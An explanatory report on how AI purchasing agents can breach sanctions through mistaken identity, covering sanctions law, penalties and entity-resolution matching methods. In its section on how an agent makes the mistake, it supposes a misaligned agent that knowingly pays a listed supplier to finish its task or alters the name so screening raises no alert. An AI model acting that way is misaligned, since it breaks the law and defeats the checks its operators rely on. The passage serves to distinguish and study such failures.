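# How mistaken identity can lead AI agents to breach sanctions and other legal prohibitions

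## What sanctions forbid and why an honest mistake can be a breach

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions that governments place on dealings with particular countries, organisations or people, usually to change their behaviour or to keep money and goods from them. Many sanctions work through published lists of names. A business that pays, buys from or ships to someone on such a list may break the law, in some countries even if it didn't know who the other party was. Some businesses now hand payments, purchases and shipping to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as search, email or payment. An agent can follow its instructions and apply the sanctions rules as its developers intended, and still pay a forbidden party because it has mistaken that party for someone else.

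### Sanctions lists and asset freezes

Four bodies issue the lists that matter most in international trade. The United Nations Security Council keeps lists that bind its member states, which implement them through their own laws. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issues the lists. Its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), contains thousands of names and name variants, along with ships and aircraft, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). The European Union publishes its lists in annexes to regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The United Kingdom has used a single UK Sanctions List since 28 January 2026. Previously, the UK Treasury also kept a separate list of asset-freeze targets, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *UK Financial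 Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026). A listed party is a person, company, ship or other entity that a government has named on a sanctions list. Official texts often use "designated person" or "blocked person" instead.

The lists overlap but are not identical, and one payment can fall under several of them. OFAC's rules apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and to US companies, including their foreign branches. They also forbid foreigners from causing a US person to commit a violation. British rules cover any conduct with a "UK nexus". Using a clearing service in the UK may be enough to create one, according to *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026) from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that imposes civil penalties. A trading firm based in neither country may therefore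 need to check a single invoice against both countries' lists.

How easily anyone can recognise a listed party depends on what its list entry contains. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014), the EU's main asset-freeze law over the war in Ukraine, requires its annex of listed parties to include identifying information "where available". For a person, this may include aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, and passport number. For a company, it may include the place and date of registration and the registration number. These details, called identifiers, distinguish a listed party from its namesakes, which are other people or companies with the same or nearly the same name.

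The qualification "where available" matters because many people can share a name. The Council of the European Union's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024) acknowledges this and adds that even with more identifiers, it may be difficult to tell a listed party from an unlisted one. It nevertheless states that scarce identifiers "cannot justify dealings with a designated person or entity", so whoever checks the list bears the risk when an entry contains little identifying information.

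The usual consequence of a listing is an asset freeze, called "blocking" in American texts. Article 2 of the EU regulation freezes all funds and economic resources that belong to a listed party or that a listed party holds or controls. It also forbids anyone to make funds or economic resources available to a listed party, directly or indirectly. "Funds" include cash, deposits, shares, letters of credit and bills of lading, while "economic resources" are any other assets that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. In practice, the freeze mostly affects banks, while the ban on making funds available affects anyone who pays an invoice, including any agent with access to a payment tool.

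Receiving fair value in return is no defence. The Council's paper treats payment for goods and services as one way of making funds available. It also cites the EU Court of Justice's *Möllendorf* judgment, under which the ban on handing over economic resources applies whatever the other side pays for them. An existing contract is no defence either, because the freezing regulations override contracts signed before the rules came into force. The freeze also covers many unlisted companies because listed parties own them.

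The payer also cannot simply take back a mistaken payment. In the EU, someone who transfers money to a frozen account without permission and says it was an error must ask the national authority to authorise the return, so that the authority can check the explanation. In the United States, a business that holds a blocked payment puts it in a separate interest-bearing account and reports it to OFAC within ten business days. The listed party keeps legal title to the money but cannot use it.

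### Other prohibitions that turn on identity

Several other bodies of law also depend on who the other party is, but they forbid less than an asset freeze or bind fewer people. OFAC, for example, keeps non-blocking lists. Some bar Americans from buying a company's publicly traded securities, and others bar them from opening certain accounts for a foreign bank. Other dealings with the same party may remain lawful.

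Export-control lists restrict exports of goods, software and technology. The best known is the US Commerce Department's Entity List. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled items to a company on that list, and officials usually refuse one, but the listing alone does not stop the exporter from buying from the same company. Exclusion from public contracts, often called debarment, is narrower still, binding public bodies that award contracts and, in some cases, contractors that hire subcontractors. A private firm spending its own money may trade with a debarred supplier.

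The right response to a match therefore depends on the list and on the transaction. An agent that orders parts, ships them abroad and helps to prepare a government bid could face three different rules about one company. To apply any of them correctly, someone must first work out which company it is.

### Liability for civil breaches

American sanctions law imposes strict liability, which means that liability does not depend on fault. OFAC may impose a civil penalty on a US person who neither knew nor had reason to know that the activity was unlawful. OFAC encourages businesses to run a compliance programme and describes what a good one contains, but its basic requirement is only that people do not violate the sanctions. The most common way to meet that requirement is screening, which means comparing customers, counterparties or payments with sanctions lists. A firm that screened diligently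 but missed a listed supplier has still committed a violation, just like a firm that never screened, although OFAC responds to the two differently.

OFAC's enforcement guidelines form an appendix to the eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997), in the online edition of the US federal rules. They set out eleven factors, lettered A to K:

- A: wilful or reckless violation of the law
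- B: awareness of the conduct
- C: harm to the aims of the sanctions programme
- D: the violator's own characteristics, such as size, sophistication and past record
- E: the compliance programme in place at the time
- F: the remedial response
- G: cooperation with OFAC
- H: timing, particularly a violation soon after a new name joined the list
- I: enforcement action by other agencies
- J: the likely effect on future compliance
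- K: anything else relevant to the case

OFAC places particular emphasis on factors A and B, and both bear directly on mistaken identity. Under A, OFAC asks whether there were warning signs that should have alerted the violator. Under B, it asks whether the violator should reasonably have known "based on all readily available information" and with reasonable diligence. A registration number that contradicted the rest of the file would be hard to explain away under either factor. When it applies factor B to a corporation, OFAC looks chiefly at supervisors and managers. It also asks whether a business process kept them from knowing, and whether the company designed the process for that purpose or for some legitimate reason. A company that lets an agent approve payments unsupervised is likely to face these questions.

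OFAC also uses the factors to decide whether a case is "egregious", which determines the starting point for the penalty. The statutory maximum in the table comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions programmes. It is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

| | Violator discloses the breach first | OFAC learns of it another way |
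|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious case | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 | An amount from a fixed scale, up to $377,700 |
| Egregious case | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

If a company pays $40,000 to a listed supplier that it honestly mistook for another firm, and OFAC judges the case non-egregious, the fixed scale sets a base penalty of $50,000. The base falls to $20,000 if the company reports the mistake before OFAC finds it. If OFAC judges the same payment egregious, the base is $377,700, or $188,850 if the company reports it first. OFAC then adjusts the base, with a reduction of up to 25% for a first violation. It may also impose no penalty and instead close the case, send a cautionary letter or record a formal finding of violation. Honesty and care can therefore greatly reduce the penalty, but the payment is still a violation.

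Britain adopted a similar rule in 2022. Until then, OFSI could impose a penalty only if it proved that the person knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were in breach. In *New enforcement powers*, OFSI's director, Giles Thomson (2022), announced the end of that requirement as part of the government's response to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. For breaches on or after 15 June 2022, the statute requires the Treasury to ignore any requirement in sanctions law that a person "known, suspected or believed any matter". OFSI must still establish that the breach happened on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

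The maximum British civil penalty is £1 million or half the value of the funds involved, whichever is greater. According to WilmerHale, OFSI will seek legislation to raise this to £2 million or the full value. After finding a breach, OFSI still considers what the person knew, including whether they intended to break the rules, were reckless or wilfully ignorant, or should have known better. It gives credit for careful research into who owned or controlled a company if the person reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith.

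Between 8 and 24 February 2023, Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments, worth just over £77,000, to and from the account of a person on the sanctions list. WilmerHale attributes the breach at least partly to a difference in spelling between the name on the customer's British passport and the name on the list. The bank's parent company reported the matter promptly and received a 50% discount. OFSI's *Imposition of monetary penalty* (2026) still records a penalty of £160,000, about twice the value of the payments. WilmerHale sees a pattern of accidental, relatively low-value, self-reported breaches in OFSI's recent cases. Published penalties of this kind are a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because they depend on someone noticing the mistake and reporting it.

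EU law is more lenient about honest mistakes. Article 10 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014), as first adopted, excludes liability "of any kind" for people who did not know, and had "no reasonable cause to suspect", that they were breaching the freeze. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (July 2026) changes several other articles but not Article 10.

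According to the preamble of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1739* (2024), however, nobody can invoke this protection after failing to carry out appropriate due diligence, which should take account of public or readily available information. For example, an operator who skipped "simple checks or inspections" could not rely on it. The regulation does not specify how much checking is appropriate beyond that, and member states set their own penalties.

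The three systems differ in practice when a payer's check was reasonable but still failed. Suppose a supplier is on the list under a spelling that no sensible search for the name on its invoice would have found. A US or British payer has committed a breach and depends on the regulator's leniency, while a payer subject only to EU law has a defence. If an ordinary search would have found the supplier, all three payers can be liable.

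### The higher standard for crimes

Criminal liability depends on the accused's state of mind. In the United States, the government typically has to prove a wilful or knowing violation, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. British criminal law still requires that the person knew or had reasonable cause to suspect, because the 2022 change applies only to civil penalties. A conviction can bring up to seven years in prison. "Reasonable cause to suspect" is a lower standard than wilfulness, and a person who overlooked an obvious clue could meet it without wanting to help the listed party.

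A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make intentional sanctions violations a crime, and extends this to serious negligence in the trade of military and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). A separate provision of the Ukraine regulation deals with circumvention, meaning activity whose object or effect is to get around the sanctions. Since Council of the European Union Regulation 2024/1739 amended that provision, it covers deliberate evasion and also anyone who is aware that an activity may circumvent the sanctions, accepts that possibility and takes part anyway. Innocently confusing two companies falls well outside this test, but a payer who suspects that a middleman is fronting for a listed party and pays anyway is much more likely to meet it.

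### Misses and false alerts

When screening software finds a possible match, it raises an alert, which a person or a second program reviews. Clearing an alert means deciding that it does not concern the listed party. A miss, or false negative, occurs when screening or review lets a listed party through. A false alert, or false positive, is an alert about someone who is not the listed party.

The law punishes the first error far more heavily. The penalties described above all apply to dealings with real listed parties. A business that wrongly refuses or freezes a payment faces much less legal risk, at least in the EU, because Article 10 also protects anyone who freezes funds in good faith, unless the person affected can prove negligence. The Council of the European Union goes further in its best-practice paper, advising businesses to avoid dealing with anyone who fully matches the available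 identifiers, unless it is clear that this is a different person.

The innocent party then has to do much of the work of correcting a false alert. OFAC suggests that people whom a company has confused with a listed party send the company a screenshot of the official search results and a copy of their identity document. If a bank has already blocked their money, they must apply to OFAC for its release. Under the rules in the eCFR, the application includes identification, where applicable, and explains why the blocking was an error.

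One reason for this imbalance is that an asset freeze is meant to deny resources to the listed party, and a payment that gets through may be spent or moved the same day. A bank that wrongly holds a payment can release it later. Requiring proof of fault would also favor the firms that checked least, because they could most easily claim ignorance. That is a weaker objection to the EU's approach, which already withholds protection from those who skipped simple checks.

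False alerts still do harm. The Council's paper gives the example of a refugee who needs a bank account to receive welfare payments and whose details match a listing. Officials can authorise a listed person to draw on frozen money for food, rent and medicine, so a namesake without that permission could end up worse off than the listed person. The paper therefore recommends letting the refugee open an account and treating the money in it as frozen while the authorities investigate, with the same permissions available for basic needs. A business that uses an agent to pay suppliers has a strong legal reason to make it stop too many payments, despite the obvious commercial reason to let more through.

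### How an agent makes the mistake

Suppose a manufacturer tells its purchasing agent to pay Corvane Marine Supply $40,000 for pump parts. The agent searches a company database and finds two firms, Corvane Marine Supply Ltd and Korvan Marine Supplies. It picks the first, an old company with a tidy record, checks it against the sanctions lists and finds no match. The agent then pays the invoice using the bank details printed on it. But the invoice came from the second firm, which is on a sanctions list and had spelled its name "Corvane" on the invoice.

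The screening result in this story was correct, but it was for a company that never received the money. The error came earlier, during entity resolution, which is the step of deciding whether two records describe the same person, company or thing. Once the agent had matched the invoice to the wrong database record, it could do every later step competently and still cause a breach. Its log would even look reassuring, because it would show a clean sanctions check just before the payment. The agent could have escalated the case, passing it to a person or a stricter check instead of deciding itself, but only if it had treated the two similar names as a problem.

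Much research on AI safety deals with a different danger, that of a misaligned system, whose goals diverge from what its developers or users intended. A misaligned purchasing agent might recognise the supplier as a listed party and pay it anyway in order to finish the task. It might alter the name so that the screening software raised no alert. The agent in the example has no such aim. It is trying to obey the sanctions rules, and it holds a false belief about who the supplier is. ("Belief" is shorthand here for the information on which the agent acts, whatever goes on inside the model.)

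The payment record alone may not be enough to tell which of the two failures occurred, because the same money reaches the same account either way. One way to find out is to rerun the task and show the agent the supplier's true registration number beside the matching list entry. An agent that had only mistaken the supplier's identity should then stop, while one determined to complete the purchase would pay anyway or look for a workaround. Better identifiers and better matching help prevent the first failure, but they do little to stop an agent that is unwilling to comply, so that failure needs a different remedy.

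Civil liability can arise in both cases in the United States and Britain. It falls on people and organisations, because sanctions laws bind them. Intent still affects the size of the penalty and any prosecution. Cases between the two are harder. Suppose the agent had noticed that the invoice gave a different country from the database record, written this down, and paid without resolving it. Nobody wanted to pay a listed party, but OFAC considers whether there were warning signs, and the company's own log would clearly show that the agent had noticed one and paid anyway.

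## How software decides whether two records describe the same party

Entity resolution software usually works in six steps, and it can miss a listed party at any of them. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the process as a pipeline in which each step works only with the previous step's output. The table below divides the process a little more finely than the paper does.

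| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Raw records from an invoice, a company register or a sanctions list | Records with the same fields in the same format |
| Candidate search | One cleaned record and the whole list | A few list entries worth comparing closely |
| Field comparison | The record and one candidate | A degree of agreement for each field |
| Scoring | The agreements and disagreements | One number for the pair |
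| Decision | The score and one or more thresholds | Match, non-match or review |
| Grouping | All the pairs that count as matches | One profile for each party |

A firm that screens a payment runs the first five steps to compare its own record of the payee with the list. The supplier of the list data has often already run all six to merge entries that several governments have published about the same person. OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists with other public records, merges 293 sources this way, as Smith, Sesodia and colleagues describe in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026).

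### Cleaning the records

The software cleans each record by splitting it into fields, such as surname, street and country, and replacing variant spellings of common words with a standard one. The US Census Bureau's software, which Winkler describes in *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (2006), uses a lookup table to change every form of "Incorporated" to "Inc." It then breaks the name into labelled parts, so "Smith & Son ENTP" becomes a surname, a suffix and a business word.

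A common failure is to put part of a name in the wrong field. *Record Linkage Software and Methods for Merging Administrative Lists* (Winkler, 2001) gives the example of one person who appears as both Kim Cheung and Cheung Kim, because some records put the family name first. If the software always takes the last word as the surname, the two records won't match on either first name or surname, even though they contain the same words.

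Company names pose their own problem because name-cleaning software has to recognise legal endings such as "Ltd" or "GmbH" before it can discount them. *Tuning the matching algorithm* warns that OpenSanctions' company matching is particularly vulnerable to misspelt endings, such as "Lymited" for "Limited".

Cleaning can also remove too much. OpenSanctions at first tried to choose one official form of each name, according to its *More than a Technical Problem*, but gave up because people and companies often have many equally valid names. A spelling discarded during cleaning may be the one on an invoice that needs screening.

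### Candidate search

Comparing every record in one file with every record in another soon takes too much computation, since two files of 100,000 records produce 10 billion pairs. Candidate search, which researchers usually call blocking, quickly picks out the pairs worth comparing closely. In an example from Winkler, two lists of 300,000 businesses produce 90 billion pairs, but only 30 million of those pairs share a postal code. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) also describes filtering, which quickly finds the pairs likely to reach a chosen similarity score. Some systems use both methods.

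A rule that two records must share a postal code assumes that every postal code is correct, as Binette and Steorts say of such rules in general. But records of the same business can have different postal codes even when nobody has made an error. Winkler describes a petrol station that appears in different lists under its own address, its owner's home address and its accountant's office. A search by postal code could put those three records in separate blocks and never compare them.

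*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) calls the pairs that blocking leaves out "implicit positive non-links". The software treats them as definite non-matches although it has never compared them. If blocking leaves out a listed party, the software never compares its date of birth or gives it a score, and no reviewer sees an alert. The firm's log shows the same clean result as it would for a payee who resembled nobody on the list. A better matching model cannot recover the entry, and a more careful agent can do so only by running a different search.

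The two firms from the purchasing example show how easily this happens. Soundex, a phonetic code from the early twentieth century, keeps the first letter of a name and turns the consonants that follow into up to three digits. "Corvane" becomes C615 and "Korvan" becomes K615. The names sound almost the same, but a search for Corvane that retrieved only entries with an identical code would miss Korvan. A looser search would have shown the agent Korvan's entry. Strictly, that would have been a false alert, because the registered company called Corvane is not on any list, but the agent would have learned that a listed firm with nearly the same name worked in the same trade.

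Designers reduce these losses by running several searches and keeping any pair that at least one of them finds. Winkler reports a test on the 2000 US census in which 11 blocking rules together kept about one pair in 100,000 while retaining 99.5% of the known true matches. Some of the hardest pairs to find were records of children listed under their father's surname in one record and their mother's in the other. In these pairs, one record lacked the date of birth, the other lacked the street address, and the two had no three consecutive letters in common.

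Many newer systems index short runs of letters instead of whole words. "Corvane" and "Korvan" share the runs "orv", "rva" and "van", so such an index would bring them together. OpenSanctions indexes these runs along with passport numbers, tax numbers and phone numbers, according to Smith and colleagues. Missing data can defeat this method too. *An Ensemble Blocking Scheme for Entity Resolution of Large and Sparse Datasets* (2016) notes that when enough values are missing or vary, two records of the same entity may not share a block. Putting every record in a single block would solve this, but the software would again have to compare every pair.

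A user can also narrow the search too far. OpenSanctions' *The request* describes a live screening service that searches for candidates and then scores them. Users can restrict the search to particular datasets, but some entries, such as relatives and close associates of politicians, often exist only in the full collection, so a narrower search misses them.

Winkler calls it an open problem to estimate the share of true matches lost to blocking. The share is hard to estimate because nobody has looked at the discarded pairs. Published accuracy figures can also leave out these losses. Smith and colleagues test matching methods only on pairs that had already passed through OpenSanctions' candidate search, so a recall of 99.4% on those pairs does not account for listed parties that the search missed. If a search kept 98% of listed parties and the matcher caught 99.4% of those, the whole system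 would catch 97.4%. It would miss 2.6%, more than four times the 0.6% that a test of the matcher alone would show.

### Comparing names and other fields

The simplest comparison checks whether two fields are identical, and it often fails. In one set of census records from St Louis, 25% of first names and 15% of surnames differed between two records of the same person, according to Winkler. Winkler (2005) estimates that typing errors in 5% of the entries in each field can make an exact search miss 20% of true matches, because the errors add up across fields.

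Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. Turning "Korvan" into "Corvane" takes two edits, replacing K with C and adding a final e. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, the software divides the number of edits by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1. Here that is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71.

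The Jaro-Winkler measure counts shared letters instead. Yancey (2005), in *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage*, sets out the calculation:

1. Halve the length of the longer name, round down and subtract one. Two identical letters count as shared if their positions differ by no more than this number. For "Corvane", with seven letters, the limit is two positions.
2. Count the shared letters, c. "Korvan" and "Corvane" share o, r, v, a and n, so c is 5.
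3. Count the shared letters that appear in a different order, halve that number and round down to get t. Here t is 0.
4. Average c divided by the length of one name, c divided by the length of the other, and (c − t) divided by c. That gives (5/6 + 5/7 + 1)/3, or about 0.85.
5. Add a bonus for a shared beginning, equal to one tenth of the gap between the score and 1 for each opening letter in common, up to four letters. These names start with different letters, so the score stays at 0.85.

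If the list had spelled the name "Corvan", the edit similarity to "Corvane" would have been 0.86 and the Jaro-Winkler score 0.97. With a Jaro-Winkler threshold of 0.9, the software would catch "Corvan" but miss "Korvan". The bonus for a shared beginning suits typing errors, which become more likely towards the end of a word, but it helps much less when someone has changed the first letter.

The two measures also treat swapped letters differently. Winkler gives "Marhta" and "Martha" an edit similarity of 0.67 but a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.96. Neither measure uses any information about names beyond their spelling. "Dwayne" and "Duane", which could easily refer to the same man, get a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.84, and the separate surnames "Jones" and "Johnson" get 0.83.

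Token comparison splits names into words and counts how many they share. It handles changes in word order well, so "Kim Cheung" and "Cheung Kim" match perfectly. It handles small spelling changes badly. For example, "Corvane Marine Supply" and "Korvan Marine Supplies" share only the word "Marine". Many systems give more weight to rare words, so that match would count for little among shipping suppliers. Phonetic comparison uses codes such as Soundex to match names that sound alike. How well this works depends on the language and the alphabet, and OpenSanctions warns that its own phonetic methods do not support non-alphabetic writing systems.

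Real systems combine several of these methods. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* explained that the agency's public search page used Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and compared both the whole name and its separate parts. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021, and its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) advises users to repeat any tests they ran on the old version. Only the name field allows approximate matches, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), so the tool does not allow for even a small error in an identity number.

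### Turning agreements into a score

After comparing the fields, the software has to weight each match. Many screening programs use fixed percentages. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, report that Dutch banks commonly give 70% of the score to the name and 15% each to date and place of birth. An exact match on a very common name then scores the same as one on a very rare name, although the rare name is much stronger evidence that the records describe the same party.

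Howard Newcombe and colleagues tried an early form of the standard statistical method for this problem in 1959, linking 34,138 Canadian birth records to 114,471 marriage records. Binette and Steorts recount that the program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong. Fellegi and Sunter gave the method its mathematical form ten years later.

The Fellegi-Sunter model uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when two records describe the same person. It falls below 1 because of typing errors, changes of name and missing details. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the Splink matching software that Britain's Ministry of Justice uses, puts u for date of birth at about 0.0001, because an age range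 of about 30 years contains roughly 10,000 possible dates.

Each field then adds a weight to the total:

- If the field agrees, the weight is log2(m/u).
- If the field disagrees, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. The table gives the weights for a date of birth, a rare surname and a common surname.

| Field | m | u | Weight for agreement | Weight for disagreement |
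|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.0001 | +13.24 | −5.06 |
| Rare surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Common surname | 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.25 | −4.25 |

The calculation also needs prior odds, the odds that two records match before anyone has compared them. Suppose a firm compares 100 counterparties with 10,000 list entries, making a million pairs, and expects one true match among them. The prior odds are about one in a million, a weight of −19.93.

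If a customer and a list entry agree on date of birth and on the rare surname, the total is −19.93 + 13.24 + 9.89 = 3.20, which means odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of a match, or a probability of 90%. If they agree on date of birth and on the common surname instead, the total is −2.44, which means odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16%.

Among a million pairs of different people, about five will agree by chance on both the common surname and the date of birth (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001). If there is also one true match, it has a 92% chance of agreeing on both. A reviewer who looks at every pair that agrees will therefore see roughly five innocent people for each listed one. With the rare surname, only one in ten million pairs of different people agrees on both by chance, so nearly all the pairs that agree are true matches.

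This is a base-rate effect. Listed parties are so rare among the people a firm deals with that a match may be unlikely even when the evidence seems conclusive, such as the same surname and birthday. Winkler notes that a large file may contain more than 30,000 people called John Smith, or about 1.5 for every date of birth. Even a full name and date of birth may therefore not identify one person.

One more identifier can change the result. Suppose the records also give a place of birth, with m at 0.9 and u at 0.01. Agreement multiplies the odds by 90, raising them from 0.18:1 to about 17:1 for the common-surname pair. Disagreement divides the odds by about 10, lowering them from 9:1 to roughly even for the rare-surname pair.

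When a list entry has no date of birth, the software cannot compare that field. One of Fellegi and Sunter's methods gives a missing name a weight of zero, while the Australian Bureau of Statistics calculates a separate weight for missing values, in case the gap is informative. If the missing date of birth gets no weight, agreement on the rare surname alone leaves the odds at about 1,050 to 1 against a match. This explains much of the difficulty with the sparse list entries that EU law allows. A firm that screens on names alone can expect nearly all its alerts to be false, and Kim and Yang put the share of false alerts in current systems at over 90%.

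Scoring can also give a true match a low score. If someone has mistyped the date of birth of the listed person with the rare surname, the software counts it as a disagreement, and the odds fall from 9 to 1 in favor of a match to about 1 in 35,000. With m at 0.97, the date of birth will disagree for about 3% of listed parties. Software can reduce the effect by giving partial credit to dates that differ by one digit, but the Dutch scheme that Kim and Yang describe requires an exact match on date of birth.

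The weights must also suit the population. Winkler notes that the surname Martinez is relatively rare in Minneapolis and common in Los Angeles, so agreement on it is stronger evidence of a match in Minneapolis. If an importer estimated u from its domestic customers and applied it to foreign suppliers, it could treat a surname that is common abroad as though it were rare.

### The independence assumption

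Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent of one another, both among pairs of records that match and among pairs that don't. If two records describe the same person, an error in the name must not make an error in the address more likely. If they describe different people, a shared surname must not make any other field more likely to agree.

Names and nationalities violate this assumption. Suppose 5% of a firm's customers have the common surname from the example, and nearly all of them, but hardly anyone else, come from one country. Anyone who shares the surname will almost certainly share the nationality too, so nationality adds almost no evidence. The model still treats it as independent evidence, with u at 0.05, and multiplies the odds by about 20. The odds for the common-surname pair rise from 0.18 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1, so the software now rates a match as likely.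 Relatives cause a similar problem when they share both a surname and an address.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that the method would withstand such failures if the records held enough identifying information. Later work broadly supports this. In a 2019 comparison that Binette and Steorts describe, a model that allowed for dependence between fields did better than the simple one only when the fields separated people poorly, as they do in sanctions entries with only a name and a country.

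### Thresholds and the review zone

Fellegi and Sunter's decision rule has two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and sends those in between, called "possible links", to a person. The user chooses the tolerable rates of false links and missed links, and these determine the thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule based on the same comparisons can meet the same error rates while sending fewer pairs to a person.

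Suppose a firm sets its thresholds at weights of 7 and −7, which correspond to match probabilities of about 99% and 1%. Both pairs in the worked example, at 3.20 and −2.44, fall in the review zone, where a reviewer could look for a passport number. With a single threshold at zero, the software would link the rare-surname pair and clear the common-surname one. About one in six pairs like the common-surname one involves a real listed party, which the firm would then miss.

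Fellegi and Sunter pointed out that a user who accepts high enough error rates can do without the middle zone. An agent with nobody to ask also has no middle zone, even if its developers never chose its error rates. How an agent should weigh the drawbacks of escalating against the harm of a mistake is a separate question about its training.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In matching the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey, Winkler puts the false-match rate at 0.2% for the computer-assisted process and 5% for clerks working alone. Software can account for how rare a name is across the whole file, which a clerk looking at two records cannot easily do. Clerks are more useful when they can find facts missing from the records, which in the census sometimes meant visiting the household.

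Most sanctions screening uses a single threshold. Any pair of records that scores above it raises an alert, and a payment with no such pair goes straight through. Lowering the threshold catches more listed parties but produces more false alerts. Yancey measured this trade-off using pairs of differently spelled names from matched records in the 1990 census. With the basic Jaro measure and a cutoff that 0.12% of unrelated name pairs scored above, sensitivity (roughly the share of true pairs above the cutoff) was between 42% and 46%. When the cutoff was lowered so that 1% of unrelated pairs scored above it, sensitivity rose to between 71% and 73%. Against a list of 10,000 names, that 1% would mean about 100 false candidates for every customer.

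Developers built OpenSanctions' older matching program to find every possible match and leave analysts to rule out the false ones. Smith and colleagues tested it with a very low threshold, 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It found 99.42% of the true matches among the test pairs, but it also wrongly labeled about 62% of the non-matching pairs as matches. That may suit a team of analysts who check every result, but an AI purchasing agent that acted on the same output would refuse many legitimate suppliers.

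Firms have no official match threshold to adopt. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend one for its search tool and tells users to base it on their own assessment of risk. The tool's slider starts at 100, which OFAC describes as an exact match, so an agent that searched for "Corvane" without changing the setting would not find "Korvan". OpenSanctions uses a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for firms that want fewer false alerts. Raising the threshold also causes more misses, which sanctions law punishes more heavily than false alerts. OpenSanctions also returns at most five results unless the user changes the limit, so a listed party with a very common name could rank sixth and go unseen.

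These scores rank candidates against one another, but an agent can easily misread them as probabilities. A reply in OpenSanctions' *Could you direct me to the API documentation for getting the data* explains that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a match. Smith and colleagues give the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The older OpenSanctions program gave the pair a score of 0.98, although the men have different fathers and their national identity numbers show that they are different people.

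### Grouping the matched records

The software groups matched pairs into profiles. According to its *Splink Master Record*, the Ministry of Justice gives one shared identifier to any records whose match probability exceeds its threshold. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three should describe one person, but the software scored each pair separately and may have rejected the match between A and C. Binette and Steorts note that such separate decisions can produce impossible combinations, and that the methods for preventing them are complex and require a lot of computing power.

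A single false link can therefore join two whole groups of records. If a supplier database merged Corvane and Korvan, the listed firm's profile would include the other's long trading history and clean registration. An agent that checked the merged profile might see only the unlisted firm's company number and find no cause for concern. The opposite mistake, leaving two records of one listed party separate, splits its identifiers between two profiles. One might hold the alias and the other the date of birth, so that neither scored highly enough to raise an alert.

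Grouping records correctly makes screening more accurate. OpenSanctions merges several governments' entries for the same person, so it can compare a customer with the fullest version of that person's name. A search for Vladimir Vladimirovitch Putin then doesn't raise an alert for Vladimir Borisovich Putin, though it might if the list gave only the first name and surname.

### Later matching methods

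Most later methods changed how software compares and scores pairs. In the late 1980s, statisticians began to estimate m and u from the files themselves, without examples labelled by a person. Learned matchers then used labelled pairs to work out how much each kind of agreement should count. OpenSanctions' older program is a learned matcher that uses a statistical model with 18 inputs, including spelling, sound, dates and identifiers.

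Neural networks came next and did not depend on hand-written comparison rules, because they could convert each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar records. Researchers then trained language models to read both records as one piece of text and judge whether they matched. Kim and Yang's 2024 experiment, from this period, found that adding language processing to a simple edit-distance program caught more listed parties but also raised more false alerts. More recently, researchers have simply asked general-purpose language models whether two records match, and the best models clearly outperform the older OpenSanctions program on sanctions data.

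Working systems have changed more slowly. OpenSanctions has used a set of fixed rules as its default method since December 2025, and in June 2026 it added a second method that imitates OFAC's search page and uses Jaro-Winkler. It says it prefers traditional methods partly because banks must be able to explain and audit what their systems do. Smith and colleagues conclude that methods for comparing two records are approaching a practical limit, and that further gains are more likely to come from finding candidate matches, grouping records and handling uncertain cases.

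## Listed parties with several spellings and innocent people with the same name

A sanctions check usually starts from a name. A listed person's name may have many legitimate spellings, only a few of which appear on the list, and this mostly causes misses. Many innocent people may also share a listed spelling, which mostly causes false alerts. But a shared name can also cause a miss when a reviewer clears a listed party using facts about someone else with the same name.

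### Why one name has several correct spellings

Transliteration means writing a word in the letters of another script. There is often no single right answer, because alphabets divide up sounds differently and several systems are in use at once. The Russian letter я, pronounced "ya", has no Latin equivalent. It becomes "ia" under the international standard for passports, "ya" in the system that American and British mapmakers use, and "ja" in German newspapers. The letter в becomes "v" in English and "w" in German.

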